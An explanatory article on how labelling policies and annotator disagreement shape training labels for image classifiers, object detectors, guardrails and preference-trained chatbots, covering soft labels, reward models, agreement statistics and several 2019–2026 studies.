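# How labelling policy and annotator disagreement cause errors and security risks in training labels

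## How a judgement becomes a training label

Many artificial intelligence systems learn from examples paired with answers, called labels. A label might be the word "cat" for a photograph, a box around a car, or a note that one of two chatbot replies is better. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels as closely as it can, so a wrong label affects those numbers just as a right one does. The annotator who supplies a label may be a paid rater, an expert, a user of the product or another language model. Annotators work under a labelling policy, the written or unwritten rules on what to label and which label is right.

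Someone first chooses the item to be labelled. Several annotators then read the policy, look at the item and answer. Someone combines their answers into a label, usually with a script, and a developer trains a model on the result. These steps are rather different when annotators assign a class to an image than when they choose between two chatbot answers.

### An image class

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million web images, each illustrating an English noun from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms under a shared definition. To find pictures for a category such as "Burmese cat", ImageNet's makers sent the synonyms to several search engines, along with translations into languages such as Chinese and Dutch (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). People had to check the results because image search engines are only about 10% accurate, according to *Towards Fairer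 Datasets* (2019).

The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw candidate images alongside the category's definition and a Wikipedia link, and marked the images that contained the object. A short policy required them to accept an image even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that annotators only had to confirm a label that automated tools had already proposed. An annotator who saw a cat on a sofa could confirm the cat but could not add a label for the sofa.

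Several annotators judged each ImageNet image independently, and an image entered a category only if it won "a convincing majority" of the votes. The number of votes needed varied by category, so an image might need five annotators for "Burmese cat" but far fewer for "cat". To set the number, the team had at least ten annotators vote on a sample of images from each category, then used those votes to estimate how likely an image was to belong there given its pattern of yes and no votes. They collected votes on each remaining image until that likelihood passed a threshold. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest on 1,000 of the categories, later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. That is a very good result, but the annotators were asked whether the named object was in the picture, so it doesn't show whether another label would have described the picture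 equally well.

In the end, the model receives a hard label, a single answer that doesn't record any doubt or disagreement. A soft label instead gives a probability for each possible answer, which can come from the shares of several votes or from the confidence that annotators state. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected soft labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They had people on Mechanical Turk sort the images and gathered about 51 judgements per image. About every twentieth trial showed a gold item, an obvious image whose answer they knew in advance, and they excluded the 14 participants who scored below 75% on these.

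Suppose 34 of 51 annotators call a blurry image a cat and 17 call it a dog. The hard label is "cat". The soft label is two thirds cat, one third dog. A classifier outputs its own probability q for each class, and training lowers a penalty, the cross-entropy:

penalty = −(p_cat × log q_cat + p_dog × log q_dog + …)

Here p is the probability in the label and q is the probability from the classifier. With the hard label, p_cat is 1 and every other p is 0, so the penalty keeps falling as q_cat approaches 1. With the soft label, the penalty is lowest when q_cat is two thirds and q_dog is one third. The hard label therefore trains the classifier to be certain of "cat", even though a third of the annotators disagreed.

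A hard label may not match the majority vote. Many projects compare annotators' votes with a "gold label", the one answer the project treats as correct, often because an expert chose it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph from the LabelMe collection with the gold label "street", although all the annotators who later judged it chose "inside city". Both answers seem acceptable, but a model trained on the gold label learns only "street" for this photograph.

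### A preference pair

A good answer to a request for advice has no standard definition, so chatbot developers often ask annotators to compare answers. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one an annotator preferred. Developers use these pairs in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a language model to follow instructions, then train a second model on human preferences, and finally use the second model's scores to improve the first (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

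*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for some 40,000 pairs of answers. The team at the chip company Nvidia drew prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, sampling by language, topic and difficulty. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. This choice of prompts and answers already limits what anyone can learn from the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that labels may become noisy and expensive if the two answers are too similar.

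Data buyers and vendors then agree on a labelling policy, a set of instructions that Lambert describes as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. Wang and colleagues, for example, had code annotators check whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, and had annotators in other languages mark down answers in the wrong language. Annotators could search the internet but could not use language models. Between three and five of them independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could also declare both answers invalid.

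Suppose five annotators compare two pairs of answers. In the first pair, a user wants to leave a secure job to open a bakery and asks for an opinion. Answer A encourages her and suggests first steps, while answer B tells her bluntly that her savings will probably run out. The annotators split 3 to 2 in favour of A. In the second pair, a user asks for the capital of Australia. Answer A gives Canberra, answer B gives Sydney, and all five annotators prefer A. A majority vote gives both pairs the same hard label, A. The soft labels would be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B in the first pair, and 1 for A and 0 for B in the second.

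A finer scale does not necessarily preserve the difference between a split pair and a unanimous one. Wang and colleagues discard any pair that an annotator called invalid. For each remaining pair, they keep the three scores closest together, drop the pair if those three differ by more than 2, and round their average to a whole number. Suppose the annotators of the split pair gave −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2. The three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1, which leaves out the two people who preferred the blunt answer about the bakery. The average is −1.67, so the pair is labelled −2, "A is better". If the annotators of the unanimous pair gave −3, −2, −2, −2 and −1, that pair is also labelled −2.

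The next step is the reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to score answers. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Almost all reward models of this type rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers for this prompt. The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with e about 2.718, turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A leads by 1, it is about 0.73, and if A leads by 2, about 0.88. The formula can also be inverted to find the lead that fits a given split of votes. A 60% vote for A corresponds to a lead of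 about 0.41, but no finite lead gives exactly 100%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability, and a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

For each pair, the training penalty is −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the score of the chosen answer rises above that of the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The only information the penalty takes from the label is which answer won. Pairs whose rounded score is 0 have no winner, so Wang and colleagues leave them out of reward-model training.

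Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took this route to build InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Their prompts came mostly from users of OpenAI's own interface, with at most 200 from any one user. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, and to save time each ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and one of nine contains 36. One person's ranking can therefore add 36 comparisons to the training data, which is a good reason to process all pairs from one prompt together, as the researchers did. They then let the language model write answers, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. They say the resulting model follows the stated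 preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use the pairs to adjust the language model directly, a method called direct preference optimisation. Both methods rely on the preference labels and on an assumption about the annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes that developers widely assume, often without saying so, that annotators choose as a formula like Bradley and Terry's predicts. The formula gives each answer one score, the same for everybody. It yields 60% for A, the encouraging answer, whether all five annotators waver and lean slightly towards it or three would always choose it and two would always choose the blunt one. These are very different situations for a developer deciding how a chatbot should talk to people.

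### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. But two people who answer at random also agree fairly often, and more often if both favour the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Imagine two annotators who each judge the same 100 pairs. They agree on 80, and each of them says "A" 70 times. Their answers must then fall out as follows:

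| | Second annotator says A | Second annotator says B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator says A | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First annotator says B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.80. If the two had answered independently of each other but kept their habits, both would have said "A" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the pairs and both "B" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa compares how far the annotators got beyond chance with how far they could have got:

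kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each annotator had said "A" 50 times instead of 70, the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of 0.60. The contractors' 72.6% agreement would give a kappa of roughly 0.45 if they chose each side equally often. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle any number of annotators, items that some of them skipped, and answers on a scale.

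An agreement score depends on the step at which it is measured. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for their pairs, using a weighted version that counts a disagreement between −3 and +3 as much worse than one between −1 and +1. But they measured this after removing outlying votes and contested pairs, and they credit the filtering with part of the result. The figure is therefore little evidence of how often the original annotators agreed. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are right, since two annotators with the same misconception can agree perfectly.

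### Four reasons behind one label

Suppose the developer of the bakery chatbot wanted frank advice, but one annotator chose the encouraging answer, A. She may have made a mistake, either by clicking A when she meant B or by reading only the opening lines because she was tired. The item or the policy may have been unclear. If the policy asks for the "more helpful" answer without saying whether a warning helps more than encouragement, she has to guess. She may also have understood the policy but hold different values, believing that an adult who has made up her mind deserves support. Or she may have chosen A deliberately, to push the model away from what its developer wanted.

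Research on disagreement has mostly dealt with the first three. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from variation that arises because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people genuinely disagree or several answers are correct. She assumes that annotators usually give their best judgement, which is reasonable for most labelling work but doesn't account for those who do not. Lambert still lists as an open question whether developers treat annotator disagreement as noise or as a signal.

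In all four cases, the recorded label consists of a prompt, two answers and the letter A. Some projects also collect a sentence of justification, which might hint at why the annotator chose A, but the Bradley-Terry penalty doesn't use it, and an annotator who wants to mislead can write a plausible one. Extra votes can show that annotators disagree, but not why. Even a 5 to 0 vote can be wrong, because all five annotators may have misread the same rule in the same way.

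## What the labelling policy decides and what it leaves open

An annotator who prefers the encouraging answer about the bakery has made a mistake if the labelling policy was to prefer frank advice, but not if it was to choose the answer she liked better, however many colleagues chose the blunt one. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that anyone who collects labels should choose between these two kinds of policy before the work starts. They write about natural language processing (NLP), but they think the choice arises for all labels.

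### One stated rule or many views

A prescriptive policy sets out one view of the right label, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. Under a descriptive policy, annotators give their own view. A social media company that removes posts under a published content policy needs prescriptive labels, because its moderation model has to apply that policy. A researcher who wants to know how beliefs about hate speech differ between groups needs descriptive labels, because detailed rules would suppress those differences.

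Under a prescriptive policy, two annotators who label the same post differently cannot both be right. Either one of them misapplied the rule or the rule doesn't settle the case, so someone should correct the label or rewrite the rule. Agreement is then a useful, if noisy, measure of quality. Under a descriptive policy, annotators can disagree without either being wrong. One of them may still have made a mistake, but the policy defines no correct answer to check the label against, so the mistake looks like an opinion. A low kappa in such a dataset measures at best how subjective the task is and is not evidence that the annotators worked badly.

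Descriptive labelling is a kind of opinion survey, so someone must decide whose views the labels should represent and then recruit enough of those people. Röttger and colleagues say this takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. They cite Sap and colleagues, who collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. A majority vote over descriptive labels discards the minority views they were meant to record.

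A prescriptive policy puts the burden on whoever writes the rules and on the annotators who must learn them. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave some posts to personal judgement. But outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, which is much harder when the rule exists only in the annotators' heads.

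Röttger and colleagues compared the two approaches using 200 Twitter posts and 60 annotators, randomly assigned to three groups of 20. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group made the same judgment as the second group but received only a short definition.

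Annotators who gave their own view agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, compared with about 67% expected by chance. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.20. With detailed guidelines, raw agreement was 93.7% and kappa was 0.78. In the control group, raw agreement was 72.5% and kappa was 0.15.

The control group is the most instructive of the three because many projects give their annotators about as much guidance as it received. The short definition did not improve agreement, and the annotators who had it disagreed on much the same posts as those who gave their own view, apparently because they fell back on their own opinions. Someone who later uses such labels might assume the annotators applied a rule, when the labels record the opinions of a few people. Röttger and colleagues think the labels in most datasets in their field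 neither apply one view consistently nor record a range of views in a way that anyone could interpret. The experiment is small, and it shows that detailed rules can make annotators consistent, but not that these particular guidelines were good.

### When is an object missing?

Labelling policy matters a great deal in object detection, not only in touchy subjects like hate speech. A label in object detection consists of a class and a box around the object. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) paid for 5,000 hours of work by annotators in India to relabel four widely used datasets. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs.

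For each class, three annotators in turn marked every possible object with a point, and each could see the points already there. Their instructions were to mark an object even if they were unsure. One person then drew a box around each marked object, and another checked or corrected it. Next, at least 11 annotators chose the object's class or pressed "can't solve". They saw a suggested class, which can bias answers towards it, so the researchers later adjusted the votes. Finally, experts removed duplicate boxes. The votes gave each object a soft label, which is a probability for each class, and the count below includes objects with one class above 0.5.

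| Dataset | Objects in the original labels | Objects in the new labels | Change | Policy for the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | The researchers' own |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | The researchers' own |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | Close to the official guidelines |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | Close to the official guidelines |

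The two datasets with the large increases are the two for which Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling policy. They studied the existing labels of COCO and KITTI and wrote rules of their own. (The Cityscapes figure is also low for another reason: on its training images, the annotators kept the old boxes and only added to them.)

The original annotators left out many of the added objects by design. COCO's annotators could draw one box around a dense group, whereas the new policy called for a box around every visible object. The number of labelled carrots in the COCO images rose from 371 to 2,039, and the number of labelled books from 1,161 to 3,218. A single box around a shelf of books is correct under the original policy but leaves dozens of books unlabelled under the new one. KITTI's original labels contain "don't care" regions, where nobody labelled individual objects. The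 new annotators labelled the objects in those regions too.

Penquitt and colleagues then compared old and new boxes to count errors. They measured the overlap of two boxes as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover, which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. They called an object "missing" from the original labels if no original box overlapped it by more than 0.1. They called a box "misaligned" if the best overlap lay between 0.1 and 0.5. On KITTI, the number of missing objects depends heavily on which objects count:

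| Objects that count on KITTI | Missing from the original labels | Relative to all original objects |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, class probability at least 0.5 | 22,710 | 57.4% |
| The same, but only outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, probability at least 0.5 | 1,179 | 3.0% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, probability at least 0.8 | 961 | 2.4% |
| The same, but only outside "don't care" regions | 397 | 1.0% |

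All five rows describe the same images and boxes. A reader could fairly quote 57% or 1% as a measure of how bad KITTI's labels are, depending on whether a tiny car in a region marked "don't care" should have had a box. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single definitive way to decide what counts as a label error.

Their main conclusion, that missing objects are the largest source of error in all four datasets, also depends on this choice. It holds when every object counts, but under their stricter setting (at least 40 pixels and a probability of at least 0.8), misaligned boxes outnumber missing objects on every dataset except Cityscapes. Under that setting, KITTI has 2,174 misaligned boxes and 961 missing objects, and COCO has 3,497 misaligned boxes and 2,685 missing objects.

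The new labels may still be better than the old ones. Three experts checked 600 KITTI images and found that the original labels lacked 41.5% of the visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. On COCO the shares were 13.1% and 6.1%. But the experts counted all visible objects, including those in "don't care" regions, so they judged the old labels by the new policy. The new annotators also overlooked some objects that the old labels included. On COCO, 3,057 original boxes had no counterpart in the new labels, and a manual review accepted two thirds of them as real objects.

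### Detectors learn the policy they are given

Researchers rank object detectors by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects and raises fewer false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against both sets of labels. On COCO, the score of the leading detector, Grounding DINO, fell from 56.9 to 52.1, and the other five scores also fell. Scores on Pascal VOC fell by similar amounts, while those on Cityscapes rose somewhat.

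The changes were much larger on KITTI. Three of the detectors had trained on KITTI's original labels. The best of them, RT-DETR-L, dropped from 78.5 to 27.3, and the other two dropped from 74.7 and 65.3 to 26.7 each. The other three detectors, which accept a class name as text and had not trained on KITTI, all improved, Grounding DINO from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable across the four datasets. This is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, where only closely ranked detectors swapped places, but Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes. Someone choosing a detector for street scenes would pick a different one depending on the labels.

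The researchers conclude that the KITTI-trained detectors overfitted, meaning that they learned the particulars of their training data and don't generalise to the real task. A more charitable reading is that the detectors learned KITTI's labelling policy, including where not to draw boxes, and then lost points for following it. Distant cars can't fully explain the drop, though, because RT-DETR-L's score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. The old and new annotators must also have differed in how they drew boxes or assigned classes. In either case, the detectors did what their labels had trained them to do, and no one could have told from the old benchmark score that another reasonable policy would cut it by two thirds.

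An annotator can rarely work out the right policy alone, because it depends on what the labels are for. A car 15 pixels tall hardly matters to a system that must brake for the vehicle ahead, but it matters to one that counts traffic. If the instructions read "mark all cars" and nobody explains the purpose, one annotator will box the distant car and another will skip it as irrelevant. At least one of these choices is wrong for the eventual user, although both annotators followed the instructions as they understood them. Penquitt and colleagues could tell their annotators to mark anything doubtful because other people would check every mark. Without those checks, the same instruction would leave many false cars in the labels. Guidelines can also be inconsistent for a single class, which is why Penquitt and colleagues dropped KITTI's "misc" category.

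### When the policy changes

A correct label can also become wrong later if the policy changes. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) study image guardrails, the models that screen pictures before a product shows or processes them. A picture of a naked body may be fine in a medical course but forbidden in an app for families. The researchers created 28 policies by combining seven kinds of risk, such as nudity, violence and regulated goods, with settings such as journalism, medical education and strict family protection. They then paired these policies with 265 images to make 2,000 test cases. For 262 of the 265 images, the right label is "block" in some cases and "pass" in others.

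To produce the labels, they separated what an image shows from what a policy forbids. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled each fact. A written rule for each kind of risk then turned the facts into a decision. Every test case has seven active rules, and the image fails if any one of them blocks it:

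block = rule_1(facts) or rule_2(facts) or … or rule_7(facts)

With this arrangement, a developer can change the policy by replacing one rule and computing new labels from the recorded facts, as long as those facts include everything the new rule needs. If a dataset records only "block" or "pass" for each image, someone has to look at every image again when the policy changes.

The facts may be wrong. The three models all agreed on 97.5% of them, but each image has about 53 recorded facts, and many must be easy, such as that a photograph of a tank contains no cannabis. The models can also make the same mistake. Human judgment provides a better check. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other.

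Many existing models failed to adjust their answers when the policy changed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, scored 61.0 on F1, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, but only 2.4 on a paired score that gives credit only for judging the same image correctly under both policies. Its answers evidently depended on the picture and very little on the rule. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview did best among the existing models, with an F1 of 70.6 and a paired score of 50.6. Song and colleagues trained a model on matched cases in which the same image has opposite labels, and it reached 76.9 and 72.1. Its F1 was 86.8 on the kinds of policy it had met in training but only 67.0 on new ones, so even this training doesn't teach a model to follow every policy.

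### What a list of principles leaves open

Chatbot developers often have no rule as definite as a ban on nudity. When the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preference pairs, it largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of such data a list of written principles would settle, and how much it would leave to the annotators' discretion, meaning their room to decide which answer is better. They take the idea from law, where judges need discretion when principles conflict or don't cover the case.

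Their method compares two answers on one principle at a time. A principle gets the value +1 if answer A fits it better, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if neither clearly does. The values for all principles then place the pair in one of three classes:

- Consensus: at least one principle has a value other than 0, and no two principles have opposite values.
- Conflict: at least one principle has the value +1 and at least one has −1.
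- Indifference: every principle has the value 0.

In one example from HH-RLHF, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer, and admits that the present résumé is bad. Answer A asks whether it is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. Answer B offers to help fix it. The human annotator preferred A. In Buyl and colleagues' analysis, A better fits the principles "avoid professional advice" and "prioritise the common good", while B better fits "be helpful" and "be non-threatening". The two principles that favour A score +1 each and the two that favour B score −1 each, so the principles conflict and the annotator had to use discretion.

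The result would change with a shorter list of principles, although the answers and the human label stay the same:

| Principles on the list | Values | Class | The human's choice of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | +1, +1, −1, −1 | Conflict | A use of discretion |
| Only the two that A fits better | +1, +1 | Consensus for A | In line with the principles |
| Only the two that B fits better | −1, −1 | Consensus for B | Against the principles |

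Buyl and colleagues call a choice "arbitrary" if it goes against a consensus. As the last row shows, the word describes how a label relates to a particular list, so even a careful and well-meaning annotator can make an arbitrary choice.

For the full study, the researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input into chatbot rules. They applied these to 2,354 test pairs from the part of HH-RLHF about avoiding harm, and to 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. This required too many judgements to make by hand, so they used OpenAI's model GPT-4o. They showed it each pair in both orders, because such models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first. They discarded cases where the order changed the outcome, about 0.7% in HH-RLHF and 3% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

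The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of the pairs and showed either consensus or indifference on the rest. Where there was a consensus, the human label went against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Taken at face value, these are the error rates for human labels that the principles could have settled.

The conflicts also show which principles the annotators prioritised. For each pair of principles, the researchers counted how often the human label agreed with each one when the two conflicted. They turned these counts into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle prevailed every time. This ranking is in effect the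 unwritten policy that the annotators applied.

Reward models learned the human ranking of principles fairly well. Buyl and colleagues compared rankings by the share of principle pairs they put in opposite order. On HH-RLHF, the ranking of a reward model based on Llama-3 8B differed from the human one on 14.3% of pairs. The language model they then trained with its scores differed on 71.2%, slightly more than the 69.0% before that training. They suggest that human priorities may get lost between the reward model and the chatbot. But they measured the language model's priorities by asking it to choose between two finished answers, and a small model may be poor at that task regardless of what it has learned about writing answers. Another small model, Mistral-7B, went against the consensus in 8% of cases in HH-RLHF and 59% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Because that difference is so large, it is hard to treat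 the figures for small models as evidence of settled priorities.

### The judge has discretion too

All these percentages depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the 21 principles. Buyl and colleagues admit that whether an answer is "respectful of non-Western perspectives" is a matter of judgement. They justify using GPT-4o by citing its high scores on general benchmarks and studies in which language models labelled text as well as people did. Neither kind of evidence shows that people would interpret these principles as GPT-4o did.

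The researchers' own results allow a partial test. They asked several language models which answer in each pair was better overall. GPT-4o went against the consensus in under 1% of cases, as expected, because the consensus came from its own readings. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it in 9.3% of cases in HH-RLHF and 6.9% in PKU-SafeRLHF, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 15.6% and 7.7%. So a capable model with no obvious source of careless errors can disagree with GPT-4o's consensus about half as often as the human annotators did. Some of the human "arbitrariness" is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o. But the models may share habits that people don't have, so one can't simply subtract their rates of disagreement from the annotators' rates.

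The comparison is also biased against the human annotators. The language models could answer that neither response was clearly better, and the researchers left those cases out of the scores. The human labels always record a preference, even if the annotator saw no real difference between the two responses. About half of the choices made in such cases would go against a consensus by chance.

The definition of consensus is also broad. Only one of the 21 principles has to favour an answer, provided that none favours the other. If one principle favours an answer because it sounds slightly less like professional advice, and the other 20 favour neither answer, a label for the other answer counts as arbitrary. The share of conflicts also depends on the list of principles. One principle puts the common good above individual preferences and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare,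 so some conflict is inherent in the list.

HH-RLHF's annotators never saw the 21 principles. Anthropic had asked for their own judgement, so the policy was closer to what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive, and a label that went against the principles broke no rule. The 28.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels are mistakes. It is better evidence that a developer who trains on these labels, believing they follow such principles, will often be wrong. To separate human inconsistency from GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles, researchers would need to have several people judge a sample of pairs on each principle and compare their answers with GPT-4o's.

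### What tighter rules gain and lose

A developer who wants to leave less open can write stricter rules. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that this at least increases agreement between annotators. Kappa was 0.78 with detailed guidelines, compared with 0.15 with a short definition. Under stricter rules, disagreements also help developers find cases that need attention, and critics can see which view the labels contain.

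Adding principles to a policy doesn't necessarily leave less to discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that it gives guidance on more pairs but also creates more conflicts between principles. Removing or narrowing controversial principles reduces conflict but leaves more pairs without guidance. A policy could settle conflicts by ranking the principles in advance. If it always put honesty above kindness, for example, it would favour honesty even in cases where most people would favour kindness.

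The other drawback is that annotators now apply one view to every case the rule covers. Suppose the bakery chatbot's developer tells annotators to prefer frank advice, and all five choose the blunt answer. The labels are consistent, and they are correct if the developer wants frankness. But three of the five would have chosen encouragement without the instruction, and the data contains no record of that. Röttger and colleagues warn that minority views are especially likely to disappear in this way if the people who hold them have no part in writing the rules.

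## Why annotators disagree

A strict policy can make five annotators agree about the bakery, but it doesn't explain why they disagreed without one. The three who preferred encouragement may have chosen it on principle, because they liked the layout of answer A, or because they had to pick something. How a developer should respond depends on the reason.

### How often votes split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied individual votes in two datasets whose publishers had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers, chose the better one or declared a tie, and said whether any preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, Nvidia's predecessor to HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues counted a difference of 1 between the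 two scores as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one.

A pair has a diverging preference if annotators choose opposite answers and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. The bakery pair qualifies, with votes of −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2. Votes of −1, −1, +1 and +1 would not qualify because all the preferences are slight. Votes of −2, −2, 0 and 0 would not qualify either, because nobody preferred the other answer.

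| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The 39% and 24% figures are not directly comparable. A HelpSteer2 annotator who gives both answers a 4 has recorded a tie, although she might have picked one if asked to compare them. Adding annotators also makes it more likely that at least one will disagree.

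Both kappas are far below the 0.89 for the filtered votes in HelpSteer3-Preference. HelpSteer2's public release also leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for this study. Anyone training on the public release cannot see that about a quarter of the original pairs had diverging votes.

### Ten causes in four classes

The researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, several of which could apply to the same pair. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check how consistently they assigned the causes. Cohen's kappa, which here counted two coders as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which here counted overlapping lists as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is moderate agreement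 on small samples, so each percentage below could be off by several points.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
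| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities: whether the model could do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or garbled content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162%, so the average diverging pair has about 1.6 causes.

One underspecified prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database. One answer describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displays a database command line and waits for input. Each does what the user asked under a different reading of the request. In another example, the answers differ in verbosity. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer lists factors to consider in 356 words while the other explains in 53 words that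 it depends on the person. Another user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea and the other lists some ways, so annotators have to weigh safety against doing what the user asked.

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but many evidently want shorter ones. The only two causes missing from the HelpSteer2 sample, safety and differing refusals, are common in MultiPref, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. How often a cause occurs therefore depends heavily on the prompts a developer chooses.

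Zhang and colleagues' data only partly supports their conclusion that most disagreements come from individual predilections and not from annotator errors. None of the ten causes they list is a slip by the annotator. The "errors" in the list are errors in the chatbot's answers, which some annotators miss or consider unimportant. If someone who wanted the short necklace answer clicked on the long one by accident, a researcher who later read the pair would see a long answer, a short answer and a split vote, and would reasonably code the cause as verbosity. The study is therefore good evidence that most split pairs give people a sensible reason to differ, but weaker evidence that these annotators differed for that reason.

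### The same people with a different task

Tastes in length or format should be fairly stable, so the same annotators should disagree about the same items each time. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) partly tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. Two annotators worked on each pair, and both judged it twice, at different times. In one task they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better answer, or neither, and said how much better it was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

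The annotators agreed about equally well in both tasks, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, but they disagreed about different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators were 3 or 4 points apart on a five-point scale, as they were for about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the choices. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that the sets were identical. Unrelated sets of about this size would overlap by a little over 0.1, so a few items may be hard in any format.

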